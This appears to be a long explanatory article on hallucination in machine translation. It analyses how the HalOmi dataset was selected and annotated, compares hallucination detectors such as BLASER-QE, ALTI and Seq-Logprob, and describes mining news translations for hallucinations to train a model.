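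The finished dataset has 1,854 translations of FLORES sentences and 1,011 translations of comments. The comments cover the ten high-resource directions and the three from English into a low-resource language. It has no comments written in Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, presumably because the researchers had no suitable collection. It also has none for Spanish to Yoruba, although Spanish comments were available.

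### Three ways of selecting translations

The researchers scored every translation with Seq-Logprob, ALTI, LaBSE, LASER, COMET-QE and a model that judges whether the source and the translation imply each other. For FLORES sentences, which have human translations, they added two scores that compare the output with a human translation. They then selected translations in three ways, separately for each direction and text source:

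1. They drew some uniformly at random, to keep the set diverse and to include good translations.
2. They drew others at random with probabilities proportional to the detectors' quantiles, which favors suspicious translations.
3. They took the translations with the worst scores.

A quantile here is a translation's position in a detector's ranking. It is 0.5 for a translation in the middle and 0.99 for one that looks worse than 99% of the others. Under the second method, a translation near the bottom of the ranking therefore has only about twice the chance of one in the middle. With a single detector, the share of draws that come from the worst fraction $f$ of translations is

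$$\int_{1-f}^{1} 2q \, dq = 2f - f^2$$

For the worst 1%, this is about 2%, so the method at most doubles the chance of finding a rare hallucination. Averaging the quantiles of several detectors would not raise that limit. Most of the hallucinations in high-resource pairs therefore probably came from the worst-scored translations.

English to Spanish shows the resulting mixture:

| Selection | FLORES sentences | Comments | Total |
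|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Weighted by detector quantiles | 31 | 33 | 64 |
| Worst-scored | 31 | 17 | 48 |
| All | 81 | 72 | 153 |

*Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 of the 153 English-to-Spanish translations in the released data, or 14%, as labelled hallucinations. Like the 9% in the German-English search, this share depends on how the translations were selected as much as on the model.

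Only the 41 uniform draws could give a direct estimate of the hallucination rate, and they are too few. Even if none were hallucinated, the true rate could be as high as 7%, since $0.93^{41} \approx 0.05$. A single hallucination among the 19 FLORES sentences would give an estimate of 5% for clean text. The two sources also need separate estimates, because a mixture of 19 encyclopedic or news sentences and 22 comments doesn't represent any text that people translate.

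The ten high-resource directions together have 403 uniformly drawn translations. Even if none of these were hallucinated, the upper bound on the hallucination rate would be about 0.7%, some 30 times the rate that the M2M-100 study reported for its smallest model on high-resource FLORES text. The uniform draws are still useful for checking whether detectors wrongly flag ordinary translations. Xu and colleagues had also mixed 50 random translations into each of their test sets.

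### How translators labeled the words

Professional linguists wrote the annotation guidelines, which had to separate hallucinations from mistranslations. When a word in the translation looked wrong, the annotator asked three questions about a source word that might have led to it:

- Do the two words belong to the same general category of meaning?
- Is there a semantic connection between them?
- Is there a reasonable theory of how one led to the other?

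A word counted as hallucinated if the answer to all three questions was no. For "tram" in place of "underground", the answer to the first question is yes, so it is a mistranslation. The third question is easy to answer yes to, because an imaginative annotator can connect many pairs of words.

The severity of a hallucination depends on how many words are hallucinated. It is word-level if there are one or two, which Benkirane and colleagues call "small", partial if there are at least three, and full if all the words are hallucinated except possibly one or two. The same scale applies to omissions. On this scale, the Stockholm hotel sentence might well count as full, although Guerreiro and colleagues classed it as only strongly detached.

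Counting words is a poor way to measure harm, as Dale and colleagues acknowledge. In one English-Spanish example, the source describes Newt Gingrich as a former "U.S. Speaker of the House", and the translation gives the chamber's full name, "Cámara de Representantes". The annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated. The addition is correct, standard in Spanish and clearly connected to "House", so it arguably should not count under the three questions. Word-level cases make up 225 of the 734 hallucinations in the dataset. If many of them are like this one, the total overstates how often the model misled readers.

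The treatment of partial hallucinations can also be hard to follow. In one English sentence, a hockey player has two goals and two assists in Washington's win over the Atlanta Thrashers. In the Chinese translation, he won two awards in a match in Atlanta but received no awards. The annotators marked the second half, which contradicts the first, as hallucinated. They left "two awards" unmarked, perhaps because awards have some connection to scoring. Yet they also marked the goals and assists as omitted, as though nothing in the Chinese corresponded to them.

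Annotators flagged translations that were garbled or in another language as incomprehensible, and the researchers discarded them. They reasoned that such text doesn't mislead users, who can see that something is wrong without reading the source. HalOmi therefore covers only failures that look like real translations.

Each language had two translators, typically with at least two or three years of professional experience. Before starting, they took a 15-item test with nine hallucinations of varying severity, five mistranslations and one incomprehensible sentence. The pass mark was 96%, which required a perfect score if each item was marked simply right or wrong. Translators who failed received detailed feedback and one more attempt, and the agency had to replace anyone who failed twice.

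One translator then did the labeling and the other reviewed it. A review can catch mistakes, but the reviewer saw the first translator's labels, so it doesn't show how much two people would agree independently. In the German-English dataset, independent agreement was low for partly detached translations, and HalOmi's finer distinctions may be at least as hard to apply.

### Inputs on which the model failed

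Dale and colleagues published a few hand-picked examples, mostly translations from English to Spanish. The table shows the Spanish output translated into English.

| Source | Translation | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A bare timestamp, "2010-11-0104:56", with a stray letter | A sentence about a bill in the field of social security | Every word hallucinated |
| ":Oh" | "Why don't you do it?" | Every word hallucinated |
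| "Selbstangabe) nur geprüfte Dokumente." (German: "self-declaration) only verified documents") | "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." | Every word hallucinated |
| "Bye," | "See you later, friend." | "Friend" hallucinated |
| ":::Jeez." | "My God." | Correct |
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | Correct |

The timestamp contains only a date to translate, and the model produced a complete sentence of its own. The German example is the end of a sentence, with a closing bracket but no opening one. Both sources give the model little information, while its training favors complete, fluent sentences.

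Some detectors flag the two correct translations as suspicious. Seq-Logprob gives "Kemet." the worst score of all the examples, even though this ancient name for Egypt can hardly be translated any other way. Short or slangy sources therefore produce both real hallucinations and false alarms, which is one reason people had to read the selected translations.

Longer comments caused milder errors. One comment, about advertising and which sections to expand, contained several mistakes and ran its sign-off, "Thanks, JG", into the last sentence. The model translated "big guys" as "cygranos", which is not a Spanish word, and dropped the sign-off. None of the four detectors shown with this example flagged the invented word.

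According to Dale and colleagues, many of the failures that detectors caught came from several sentences run together, typos, text that is not a sentence (such as dates), and very short or incomplete sentences. They note that short sentences are unusual in NLLB's training data and suggest adding more text of these kinds. The remedy is plausible, but they did not retrain the model to test it.

The examples also can't show which feature of a comment caused the failure. ":Oh" is short, lacks a final period and begins with a colon, and any of these might have mattered. Also translating "Oh" and "Oh." would have helped to separate the causes. The altered-sentence experiments are better suited to explaining such failures, although searches through unaltered text are good at finding the inputs that trigger them.

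These inputs are specific to the smallest version of NLLB, a model from 2022. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that leading language models had a hallucination rate of 0% on established test sets, so this version's failures are weak evidence about current models.

### The size and contents of the dataset

After removing incomprehensible translations and faulty annotations, the researchers had 144 to 197 translations per direction. The counts for the 18 directions add up to 2,865, which matches the total in *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024). Benkirane and colleagues used 2,859 of these after removing six that language models refused to process because of sensitive content.

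A larger total of 5,247 translations is also reported. It probably includes a second set that Dale and colleagues produced with a deliberately weakened model and had annotated by the same rules. They multiplied the output of the layers that connect the decoder to the encoded source by 0.3, so less information about the source reached the decoder. If 5,247 covers both sets, the weakened model contributed 2,382 translations.

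Himmi and colleagues appear to have used both sets. They describe over 3,000 translations in the ten high-resource directions, nearly 35% of them hallucinated. The unmodified model produced only 1,537 translations in those directions, 12.6% of them hallucinated. The right total for natural hallucinations is 2,865 translations. Papers that report results on "HalOmi" may therefore have used different data, and detectors rank differently on the two sets.

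Benkirane and colleagues' tables give the following counts for the unmodified model, grouped by type of direction:

| Directions | Translations | Any hallucination | Full hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, out of English (5) | 749 | 78 (10.4%) | 46 (6.1%) |
| High-resource, into English (5) | 788 | 116 (14.7%) | 63 (8.0%) |
| Low-resource, out of English (3) | 576 | 221 (38.4%) | 62 (10.8%) |
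| Low-resource, into English (3) | 449 | 193 (43.0%) | 29 (6.5%) |
| Spanish and Yoruba, both ways (2) | 303 | 126 (41.6%) | 18 (5.9%) |
| All (18) | 2,865 | 734 (25.6%) | 218 (7.6%) |

Omissions are also common, appearing in at least 17% of translations in every direction. A translation with both a hallucination and an omission counts as a hallucination. Most full hallucinations are also full omissions, as expected when the output is unrelated to the source. According to Huang and colleagues, many other omissions occur because the translation stops early. For instance, the model translated a sentence about the discovery of a tomb in 1922 but left out the next one, which said that robbers had hardly touched the tomb.

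The share of hallucinations is about three times as high in low-resource pairs as in high-resource ones, but the true rates probably differ by much more. If the model hallucinated on 5 of 1,000 sentences in one direction and 200 of 1,000 in another, and the detectors scored every hallucination worse than every other translation, the 31 worst-scored translations would contain 5 hallucinations (16%) in the first direction and 31 (100%) in the second. The selected translations would then show only about a sixfold difference, although the true rates differ fortyfold.

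Each translation direction also has few hallucinations. English to Russian has only five, two of them full. A much larger dataset, *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per pair. Professional translators marked the hallucinated passages.

### Whether the comments produced more hallucinations

Dale and colleagues do not report how many hallucinations came from each source, and Benkirane and colleagues break the counts down only by translation direction and severity. There is some indirect evidence that the comments served their purpose.

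German, Russian and Spanish appear in both HalOmi and the high-resource part of the M2M-100 study. HalOmi has 52 full hallucinations in the six directions between these languages and English. Translating the FLORES development set in six directions gives 5,982 translations. At the smallest M2M-100 model's hallucination rate of 0.025%, only one or two of these would be expected to be hallucinations. Even ten times that rate would give about 15, so most of the 52 probably came from comments. The estimate is rough because the models differ and the detectors used in the M2M-100 study miss some cases.

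Milder hallucinations, and hallucinations in low-resource languages, can occur without noisy text. The hockey and Gingrich sentences are ordinary, well-formed English, and each produced at least one word that the annotators marked as hallucinated. Translations from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba into English contained many hallucinations, even though none of the source sentences were comments. Noisy text is therefore most useful for finding severe failures in languages that the model otherwise translates well.

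Counting hallucinations by source in the released data would allow only a partial comparison of comments and FLORES sentences, because the two were selected differently. In the high-resource directions, 309 of the 806 FLORES translations were chosen for having the worst scores, compared with 197 of the 731 comments, and the researchers used two extra scores to choose among the FLORES sentences. The uniform draws avoid this problem, but there are only 187 from FLORES and 216 from comments. If the model hallucinated on 1% of comments and 0.02% of FLORES sentences, the expected counts would be about 2 and 0.04, too few for a reliable comparison.

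### Whether the model hallucinates more into or out of English

Dale and colleagues report that high-resource pairs had more hallucinations when translating into English, and low-resource pairs had more when translating out of it. They suggest that future work look at the role of English in NLLB to explain the contrast. But the two directions of a pair did not go through the same selection, as the counts for high-resource pairs show:

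| Language paired with English | Worst-scored comments, out of English | Worst-scored comments, into English | Hallucinations out of English | Hallucinations into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 14 | 23 | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 24 of 156 (15.4%) |
| Russian | 13 | 24 | 5 of 146 (3.4%) | 12 of 158 (7.6%) |
| Spanish | 17 | 24 | 22 of 153 (14.4%) | 33 of 160 (20.6%) |
| German | 12 | 23 | 14 of 146 (9.6%) | 15 of 155 (9.7%) |
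| Chinese | 24 | 23 | 29 of 160 (18.1%) | 32 of 159 (20.1%) |

The share of hallucinations is higher in translations into English than out of it for all five languages. For four of them, however, the translations into English also include 7 to 11 more of the worst-scored comments, the group most likely to contain hallucinations. For Chinese, where the selection was almost equal, there are 32 hallucinations into English and 29 out of it, but full hallucinations are less common into English (16) than out of it (20).

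Selection could account for the entire gap between the two directions across the four other languages. These languages have 38 more worst-scored comments into English than out of it. In the extreme case that all 38 were hallucinated, leaving them out would reduce the into-English total from 116 to 78, the same as the total out of English. If half were hallucinated, the totals would be 97 and 78, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. In the extreme case, only Arabic would still have a sizable gap, with 15 hallucinations against 8, and those numbers are small.

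The imbalance probably arose when the researchers discarded incomprehensible translations. English to Chinese and Spanish to English each have 160 translations, with the same split between sources and selection methods, and no other high-resource direction has more in any category. All ten high-resource directions therefore seem to have started with the same allocation, including 24 worst-scored comments. If so, 40 of these comments are missing from the five directions out of English and only 3 from the five into English.

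If most of the missing translations were garbled or in the wrong language, the model may have failed about equally often in both directions, but its bad translations into English would more often have been fluent enough to stay in the dataset. This is plausible because NLLB had a great deal of English to learn from, but it would be a difference in how the model fails, not how often.

The low-resource comparison has a different problem. Nearly half of the translations out of English are of comments, while all of those into English are of FLORES sentences. Benkirane and colleagues' counts also support the claim only for full hallucinations:

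| Language paired with English | Any, out of English | Any, into English | Full, out of English | Full, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashmiri | 39.7% | 41.1% | 19.0% | 9.9% |
| Manipuri | 60.4% | 71.7% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Yoruba | 14.9% | 15.1% | 7.2% | 5.5% |

If hallucinations of every severity are counted, the share is slightly higher into English for Kashmiri and Yoruba, and clearly higher for Manipuri. Benkirane and colleagues list 109 hallucinations in 152 Manipuri-to-English translations in their table, although they write elsewhere that this direction has none. The table is more credible, because Dale and colleagues state that every direction has hallucinations in at least 3% of its translations.

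Full hallucinations are more common in translations out of English for all three languages, though more than half of these cases are in Kashmiri. The comments could explain the difference, since the published examples of full hallucinations include several fragments of the kind found in comments. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues also found more hallucinations out of English in their M2M-100 study. They used FLORES sentences in both directions, so noisy text cannot explain their result, although their detector may have been biased toward it. Dale and colleagues' claim about low-resource pairs may therefore be right for severe hallucinations, but HalOmi adds little support until someone repeats the comparison without the English comments.

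## How well detectors find hallucinations in HalOmi

Because people read only the translations a detector ranks as most suspicious, the detector largely determines which rare hallucinations a search finds. Much of what researchers knew about detectors before HalOmi came from the search through one small German-English system. Dale and colleagues used HalOmi to compare nine detectors in 18 translation directions and found that several conclusions from the German-English system did not hold.

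### The score

Each translation in HalOmi has one of four labels: no hallucination, word-level, partial or full. A good detector ranks a full hallucination as more suspicious than a partial one, and any hallucination as more suspicious than a translation without one. The score for a direction uses every pair of translations with different labels:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrongly ordered pairs}}{\text{pairs with different labels}}$$

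Suppose one of four translations is fully hallucinated, one is partially hallucinated and two are fine. They form six pairs, but the pair of fine translations doesn't count because both have the same label, which leaves five. A detector ranks the translations, from most to least suspicious, as full, fine, partial, fine. Its only mistake is ranking a fine translation above the partial hallucination, so it scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. With only two labels, the score is the same as the one used for the German-English dataset.

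A detector's score for a single translation direction can depend on very few translations. From English to Russian, 141 translations contain no hallucination and five contain one, which gives 713 pairs with different labels. Each hallucinated translation is in about a fifth of those pairs. ALTI scored 0.36 in this direction and 0.97 from English to German, and a few translations could account for much of that difference. Averages over several directions are more reliable.

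### Results by resource level

Huang and colleagues list the scores of the main detectors in every direction. The averages are:

| Detector | High-resource (10 directions) | Low-resource (6) | Spanish and Yoruba (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ALTI | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Attention-based | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

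BLASER-QE is the best detector overall, with an average score of 0.83. It ties with LaBSE in high-resource directions, but LaBSE does much worse in low-resource ones. A detector that checks whether the source and the translation imply each other drops close to chance there. Dale and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the external models were trained on too little text in these languages. BLASER-QE uses sentence vectors that cover many more languages, and its developers trained it on human ratings of about 123,000 translations in 62 language pairs.

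Seq-Logprob was the most consistent of the older methods. It averaged 0.79 over all 18 directions, compared with 0.78 for LaBSE and 0.74 for ALTI. It outperformed ALTI only in the high-resource directions, and ALTI did slightly better in the others.

The earlier German-English results had instead favored ALTI and LaBSE over Seq-Logprob. When Dale and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of the fully detached hallucinations, 67% of the translations ALTI flagged were fully detached, compared with 31% for Seq-Logprob. LaBSE also clearly outperformed Seq-Logprob across all types. The datasets' different mixes of hallucinations may partly explain the change. Seq-Logprob was weakest on oscillation, which HalOmi's decoder settings mostly prevent. ALTI averages over the whole translation, so one or two hallucinated words hardly affect its score, and word-level cases make up almost a third of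 HalOmi's hallucinations.

The attention-based detector is the clearest example of a result that did not transfer. Guerreiro and colleagues designed it and reported that it ordered 87% of pairs correctly on the German-English dataset. On HalOmi it averaged 0.53. Dale and colleagues had to write their own version, but it came within two percentage points of the original results on the German-English data, so an error in their version is unlikely to explain the drop. They found that about 75% of the attention in NLLB typically falls on the end-of-sentence marker, which may obscure the differences between good and bad translations. Removing the marker didn't help much, and no variant averaged more than 0.55. Even on HalOmi's German-to-English translations the detector scored only 0.65, which suggests that the change of model mattered more than the change of languages.

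Dale and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find the individual hallucinated words. ALTI did best, scoring 0.87 in high-resource directions and 0.69 in low-resource ones, compared with 0.73 and 0.66 for the better of two measures based on log-probability. For whole translations, log-probability did better than ALTI. Log-probability tends to be low at the beginning of a word or sentence, where many continuations are possible, whether or not the word is hallucinated. ALTI is more likely to flag the ends of words. Combining the two worked better than either alone. In high-resource directions, comparing a word's log-probability with its log-probability given an empty source also helped, because a hallucinated word is nearly as probable without the source.

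### Natural and induced hallucinations

Earlier researchers often tested detectors on hallucinations they had induced. To find out whether induced hallucinations give the same results as natural ones, Dale and colleagues also tested the detectors on their second set of translations, from the NLLB model whose connection to the source they had weakened. These translations were still fluent but contained more hallucinations.

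The table shows the average scores on both sets. The last two columns are for matched samples.

| Detector | Natural | Induced | Natural, matched | Induced, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Attention-based | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| LASER | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

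Seq-Logprob detects natural hallucinations better than ALTI does, but it detects induced ones less well. A researcher who tested the two only on induced hallucinations would therefore have chosen the worse detector for natural ones.

The reversal could simply reflect the weakened model's different mix of failures, since some kinds are easier to detect than others. To test this, Dale and colleagues discarded examples until both sets had equal numbers for every combination of label, text source and translation direction. ALTI still led on the induced set, by 0.07 instead of 0.11, and Seq-Logprob still led on the natural set, by 0.04 instead of 0.05. The mix of failures therefore explains about a third of the shift in the gap between the two detectors.

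The most likely explanation is that weakening the connection to the source directly changes what ALTI measures. Its good score may partly reflect how well it detects the researchers' intervention. The matched samples support this explanation. The scores of detectors that use the model's internals changed by 0.05 to 0.11, while those of external detectors, which use only the texts, changed by at most 0.02.

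Other ways of inducing hallucinations could bias the comparison differently. For example, Xu and colleagues' altered sentences would presumably have disadvantaged ALTI, because the source's share was not lower in those hallucinations.

Xu and colleagues also found that a detector trained on induced hallucinations worked well on natural ones. This need not contradict HalOmi, because the two kinds can share symptoms that are useful for detection even if detectors rank differently on each. Induced hallucinations are therefore reasonable for developing a detector, but researchers should use natural ones to choose between detectors.

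### Testing detectors on data they helped choose

Six of the nine detectors had already been used to select HalOmi's translations, so their scores are partly circular. The other three are BLASER-QE, the attention-based detector, and a variant of ALTI that checks how much each source token was used, although this variant relies on the same internal measurements as ALTI.

As in the German-English dataset, selecting data with detectors can hurt those detectors in the evaluation as well as favor them. Suppose detectors A and B are equally good over all of a system's output. The ten translations that A rates worst are two hallucinations and eight false alarms, in random order. A researcher builds a test set from these ten and ten ordinary translations that neither detector flags.

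Pairing each of the 2 hallucinations with each of the 18 good translations gives 36 pairs. A orders the 20 pairs with ordinary translations correctly, but only about half of the 16 pairs with its own false alarms, so it scores 28/36 = 0.78. If B also rates these two hallucinations as suspicious, but not A's false alarms, it scores 1.0. If B is instead better at detecting other hallucinations and ranks these two at random, it scores 0.5.

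HalOmi used six detectors to select translations and drew some others at random, so the distortion is probably smaller than in this example. It is unknown whether the distortion widened or narrowed BLASER-QE's lead.

Comparing detectors only on the uniformly drawn translations would avoid this circularity. The six low-resource directions have 264 of these, probably including dozens of hallucinations, since hallucinations are common there. The high-resource directions have 403, but hallucinations are so rare there that the sample probably contains too few to rank detectors, which makes the circularity harder to remove for those languages.

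### Language models and other later detectors

General-purpose language models were also not used to choose the data. Benkirane and colleagues gave eight models from 2024 the source and the translation and asked whether the translation was hallucinated. They chose prompts using the two German directions and tested the models on the other 16. They measured agreement with the human labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

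In high-resource directions, Llama 3 70B scored 0.63 and BLASER-QE scored 0.46. In low-resource directions, Claude Sonnet was the best language model but only about as good as BLASER-QE. Between Spanish and Yoruba, Claude Opus averaged 0.28 and BLASER-QE 0.11, both poor scores.

Part of the difference may come from the cutoffs used to turn graded scores, such as BLASER-QE's, into a yes or no. Benkirane and colleagues set these cutoffs on the German translations, only 29 of which were hallucinated, and a cutoff that suits German may not suit Kashmiri. In low-resource directions, BLASER-QE missed far more hallucinations than Claude Sonnet did, which is consistent with its cutoff being too strict.

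On HalOmi's own score, which needs no cutoff, BLASER-QE averaged 0.81 over the 16 directions and the best language models averaged 0.65. This comparison is probably unfair to the language models, because they had to choose one of the four labels, which left many translations tied. Command R+, for example, scored 0.04 from English to Manipuri, where a random ranking would score about 0.5. Such a low score makes sense only if the calculation counted ties as mistakes. The published scores for Llama and Claude Opus are also identical in every direction, so one set is presumably a copying error. The two tests together don't show which kind of detector is better. For a search, a ranking is more useful than a yes or no, because readers can start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

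Huang and colleagues' detector, OTTAWA, matches words instead of whole sentences. It pairs each word of the translation with a source word or with an artificial "null" word, whose distance from every word is usually set at the median distance between source and translated words. A translated word with no close match in the source therefore tends to be paired with the null word, and a translation with many such words looks hallucinated. The method finds omissions by matching source words to the translation in the same way.

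OTTAWA scored 0.91 in high-resource directions, slightly above BLASER-QE's 0.89, but only 0.67 in low-resource ones. It can also distinguish hallucinations from omissions, which LaBSE cannot do because both errors make the source and translation less similar. The null word is important, since a standard word aligner without it scored 0.81 in high-resource directions. The circularity still partly affects OTTAWA, because it takes its word vectors from LaBSE, which was used to help choose the data.

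Research on other tasks is another reason for caution about detector scores. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested hallucination measures on dialogue and question answering, but not translation. Only GPT-4 agreed consistently with human labels. Two of the measures appeared to agree well with better detectors on two datasets, but only because most responses in those datasets were hallucinated and the two measures labeled every response a hallucination.

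HalOmi's high-resource data is skewed the other way, so a detector that never flags anything would classify about 97% of the English-Russian translations correctly. It would do well on plain accuracy, but not on HalOmi's score or the correlation coefficient.

The most recent comparison, *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), is the least directly relevant to HalOmi. It combthe existing datasets from six tasks in which people had marked hallucinated passages. The translation part consists of 479 Chinese-English outputs from older systems, and the detectors also saw a human translation, which would not be available when searching new text.

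GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got the best results. When it reasoned before answering, its F1 score was 0.44 for marking hallucinated words and 0.76 for identifying sentences that contained any. For words, F1 combines the share of flagged words that are really hallucinated with the share of hallucinated words that are flagged. Reasoning mainly reduced false alarms, raising the share of flagged words that were correct from 26% to 38%, while the share of hallucinated words found stayed at 66%.

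Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about where a hallucinated passage begins and ends, and some come from the human labels. Across all six tasks, GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely as labeling errors, though nobody checked that classification by hand. The modest word-level score therefore understates how often GPT-5-mini detected that something was wrong.

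### Why a good detector still flags mostly good translations

About a quarter of HalOmi's translations are hallucinated. In the ordinary output of a system for a high-resource pair, the share may be 0.02%, and this changes how useful the same detector is. Let $p$ be the hallucination rate, $s$ the share of hallucinations that the detector flags (its sensitivity) and $f$ the share of other translations that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged translations that are really hallucinated, the precision, is

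$$\text{precision} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

At a hallucination rate of 0.02%, a million translations would contain 200 hallucinations. A detector that flags 90% of hallucinations and 1% of other translations would flag 180 of those 200, along with about 10,000 of the other 999,800. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged translations would be hallucinated.

| Hallucination rate | Share of flagged translations that are hallucinated |
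|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.02% | 1.8% |

If 0.02% of translations are hallucinated, the detector can wrongly flag only about 1 in 5,600 good ones if half of its flags are to be correct.

Real detectors are far from this on the German-English dataset. Guerreiro and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of the hallucinations and measured what share of the other translations it wrongly flagged. For fully detached hallucinations, the share was 0.5% for LaBSE and 4.6% for Seq-Logprob. For all types together, it was 27% and 59%. These rates would be lower on ordinary output, because the good translations in that dataset were chosen for looking suspicious. But even with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, only about 3 in 100 flagged translations would be hallucinated.

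HalOmi's score is also a poor measure of the top of a ranking, which is the part people read in a search. For example, two detectors can both score 0.9 on a million translations that include 200 hallucinations. The first ranks 160 of the hallucinations above everything else and places the other 40 at random. The second ranks all 200 just below the 10% of good translations that it scores worst. With the first detector, the top 160 translations are all hallucinations. With the second, a reader has to check almost 100,000 good translations before reaching a hallucination.

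Low precision is a serious problem for a warning shown to users, who would soon ignore it, but it matters less in a search. With the detector in the table, readers check about 57 translations for each hallucination they find, compared with 5,000 without a detector. Requiring two detectors to agree could raise precision. If two such detectors made their mistakes independently, together they would flag 162 of the 200 hallucinations and only about 100 good translations, a precision of 62%.

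The detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because short or slangy sources can cause false alarms in several detectors at once. Requiring two detectors to agree still worked well for Xu and colleagues on news text, but it loses any hallucination that either detector misses.

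## Searching millions of news sentences for hallucinations by a language model

BLASER-QE, the best detector on HalOmi, made it possible to search a large amount of text for hallucinations without people having to read much of it. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), Tang, Chatterjee and Garg at Apple had a language model translate millions of English news sentences. They collected the translations with very bad BLASER-QE scores and used them to train the model to hallucinate less.

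### The model, the sentences and the cutoff

The model, ALMA-7B-R, has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Its developers built it on Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose language model, and tuned it for translation between English and Chinese, Czech, German, Icelandic and Russian. It was competitive with GPT-4 on WMT test sets at the time, but it is small compared with the leading models of 2026.

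Tang and colleagues tested only translation from English. They randomly drew 500,000 sentences for development and 500,000 for testing from NewsCrawl, a collection of online news. Filters removed duplicates, leftover web code, and sentences with fewer than 5 or more than 100 words, leaving about 473,000 in each set. The length filter alone would have excluded fragments such as ":Oh", on which NLLB failed in HalOmi.

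BLASER-QE rates a translation from 1 (unrelated to the source) to 5 (same meaning). The researchers converted this into a hallucination score that is higher for worse translations:

$$\text{HS}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\text{BLASER}(x,y)}{5}$$

They counted a translation as hallucinated if its score was at least 0.5, which corresponds to a BLASER-QE rating of 2.5 or lower. To check this cutoff, native speakers read the flagged development translations in two languages and found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones.

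The German set had 47 flagged translations, so 87% is 41 real failures, which leaves 6 false alarms. Six false alarms in 473,000 translations is about one in 79,000. The strict cutoff made this precision possible but missed an unknown number of milder cases.

Some of the false alarms are probably idiomatic translations. One German entry on the researchers' list of hallucinations translates "Because she was backed into a corner" with an expression meaning that she had got herself into a predicament. This shifts some of the blame to her, but it is still clearly based on the source. In Icelandic, where nobody checked the cutoff, the list includes a translation of "This is ridiculous, totally ridiculous" that uses an ordinary idiom for something outrageous. The idiom literally means "below all slabs", which may be why the score was so bad.

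### Hallucination rates and what the detector missed

The table shows the results on the test sentences. The last column gives the share of all translations that the usual repeated n-gram rule flagged.

| Target language | Flagged by BLASER-QE | Rate | Rate by the n-gram rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Czech | 179 | 0.04% | 0.22% |
| Russian | 196 | 0.04% | 0.30% |
| Icelandic | 388 | 0.08% | 0.88% |
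| Chinese | 2,192 | 0.46% | 2.53% |

The sample is large enough that even the German rate, based on 39 cases, is a fairly precise measure of how often BLASER-QE flags a translation. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.011%.

The rates leave out every hallucination that BLASER-QE scored below 0.5, and the n-gram rule suggests that there were many. The rule flagged about 520 German translations for suspicious repetition. BLASER-QE flagged only 39 German translations, of which 30 (77%) were also repetitive by the n-gram rule. The other 490 or so repetitive translations had acceptable BLASER-QE scores, perhaps because a translation that gets the content right and then repeats a phrase keeps much of its meaning.

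Tang and colleagues don't report that anyone read these 490 translations, so some may not be real hallucinations. In the 2022 German-English search, every translation the rule flagged was a real hallucination, but that search used a different system and flagged far fewer translations. If only a fifth of the 490 were real, the German rate would be about 0.03% instead of 0.01%.

The rates also depend heavily on the cutoff. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.45 raised the average rate across the five languages from 0.13% to 0.34%, and lowering it to 0.4 raised it to 1.07%. The additional translations are less likely to be hallucinations, but no score cleanly separates hallucinations from other translations.

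The researchers also ran the test on the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. Its average rate was 1.74%, nearly 14 times that of ALMA-7B-R. Most of this gap comes from Chinese, where NLLB-200 had 38,302 flagged translations, or 8%. Across the other four languages combined, it had three to four times as many flagged translations as ALMA-7B-R, though the two were close in Russian (252 and 196).

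ALMA-7B-R hallucinated more often on languages that its developers had not tuned it for, at rates of 0.16% for Spanish, 0.26% for Italian and 0.40% for French. These are three of the six languages in the highest resource group of FLORES-101, yet the model hallucinated on them 20 to 50 times as often as on German. If a language model was not trained on much of the parallel text in a language, the amount that exists is a poor guide to how often the model will hallucinate.

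### The cost of finding examples

To collect training examples, the researchers translated separate sets of sentences, using larger sets for languages with fewer hallucinations. For German, 10 million sentences produced 673 examples, about one per 15,000 sentences. For Chinese, 2 million sentences produced 8,470, about one per 240.

Translating the sentences takes almost all the computation. The researchers needed roughly 1,150 hours of processor time to run a model on an evaluation set of half a million sentences, but less than an hour on eight newer processors to train it on the examples. They acknowledge that the method takes a lot of time and computation. It also takes more computation as models improve, since a model that hallucinates half as often has to translate twice as many sentences to yield the same number of examples.

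### Quotation marks, web addresses and capital letters

Many of the failures are repetitions that begin at a recognizable point in the source. After translating "A third commented:" into Russian, the model produced an endless row of quotation marks. The Chinese translation of a headline beginning with "MORE:", about the Christmas schedules of two British soap operas, was the name of the *Irish Times* repeated over and over. The model turned a German sentence about five Indian state elections starting on November 7 into a list of dates counting up from the 7th.

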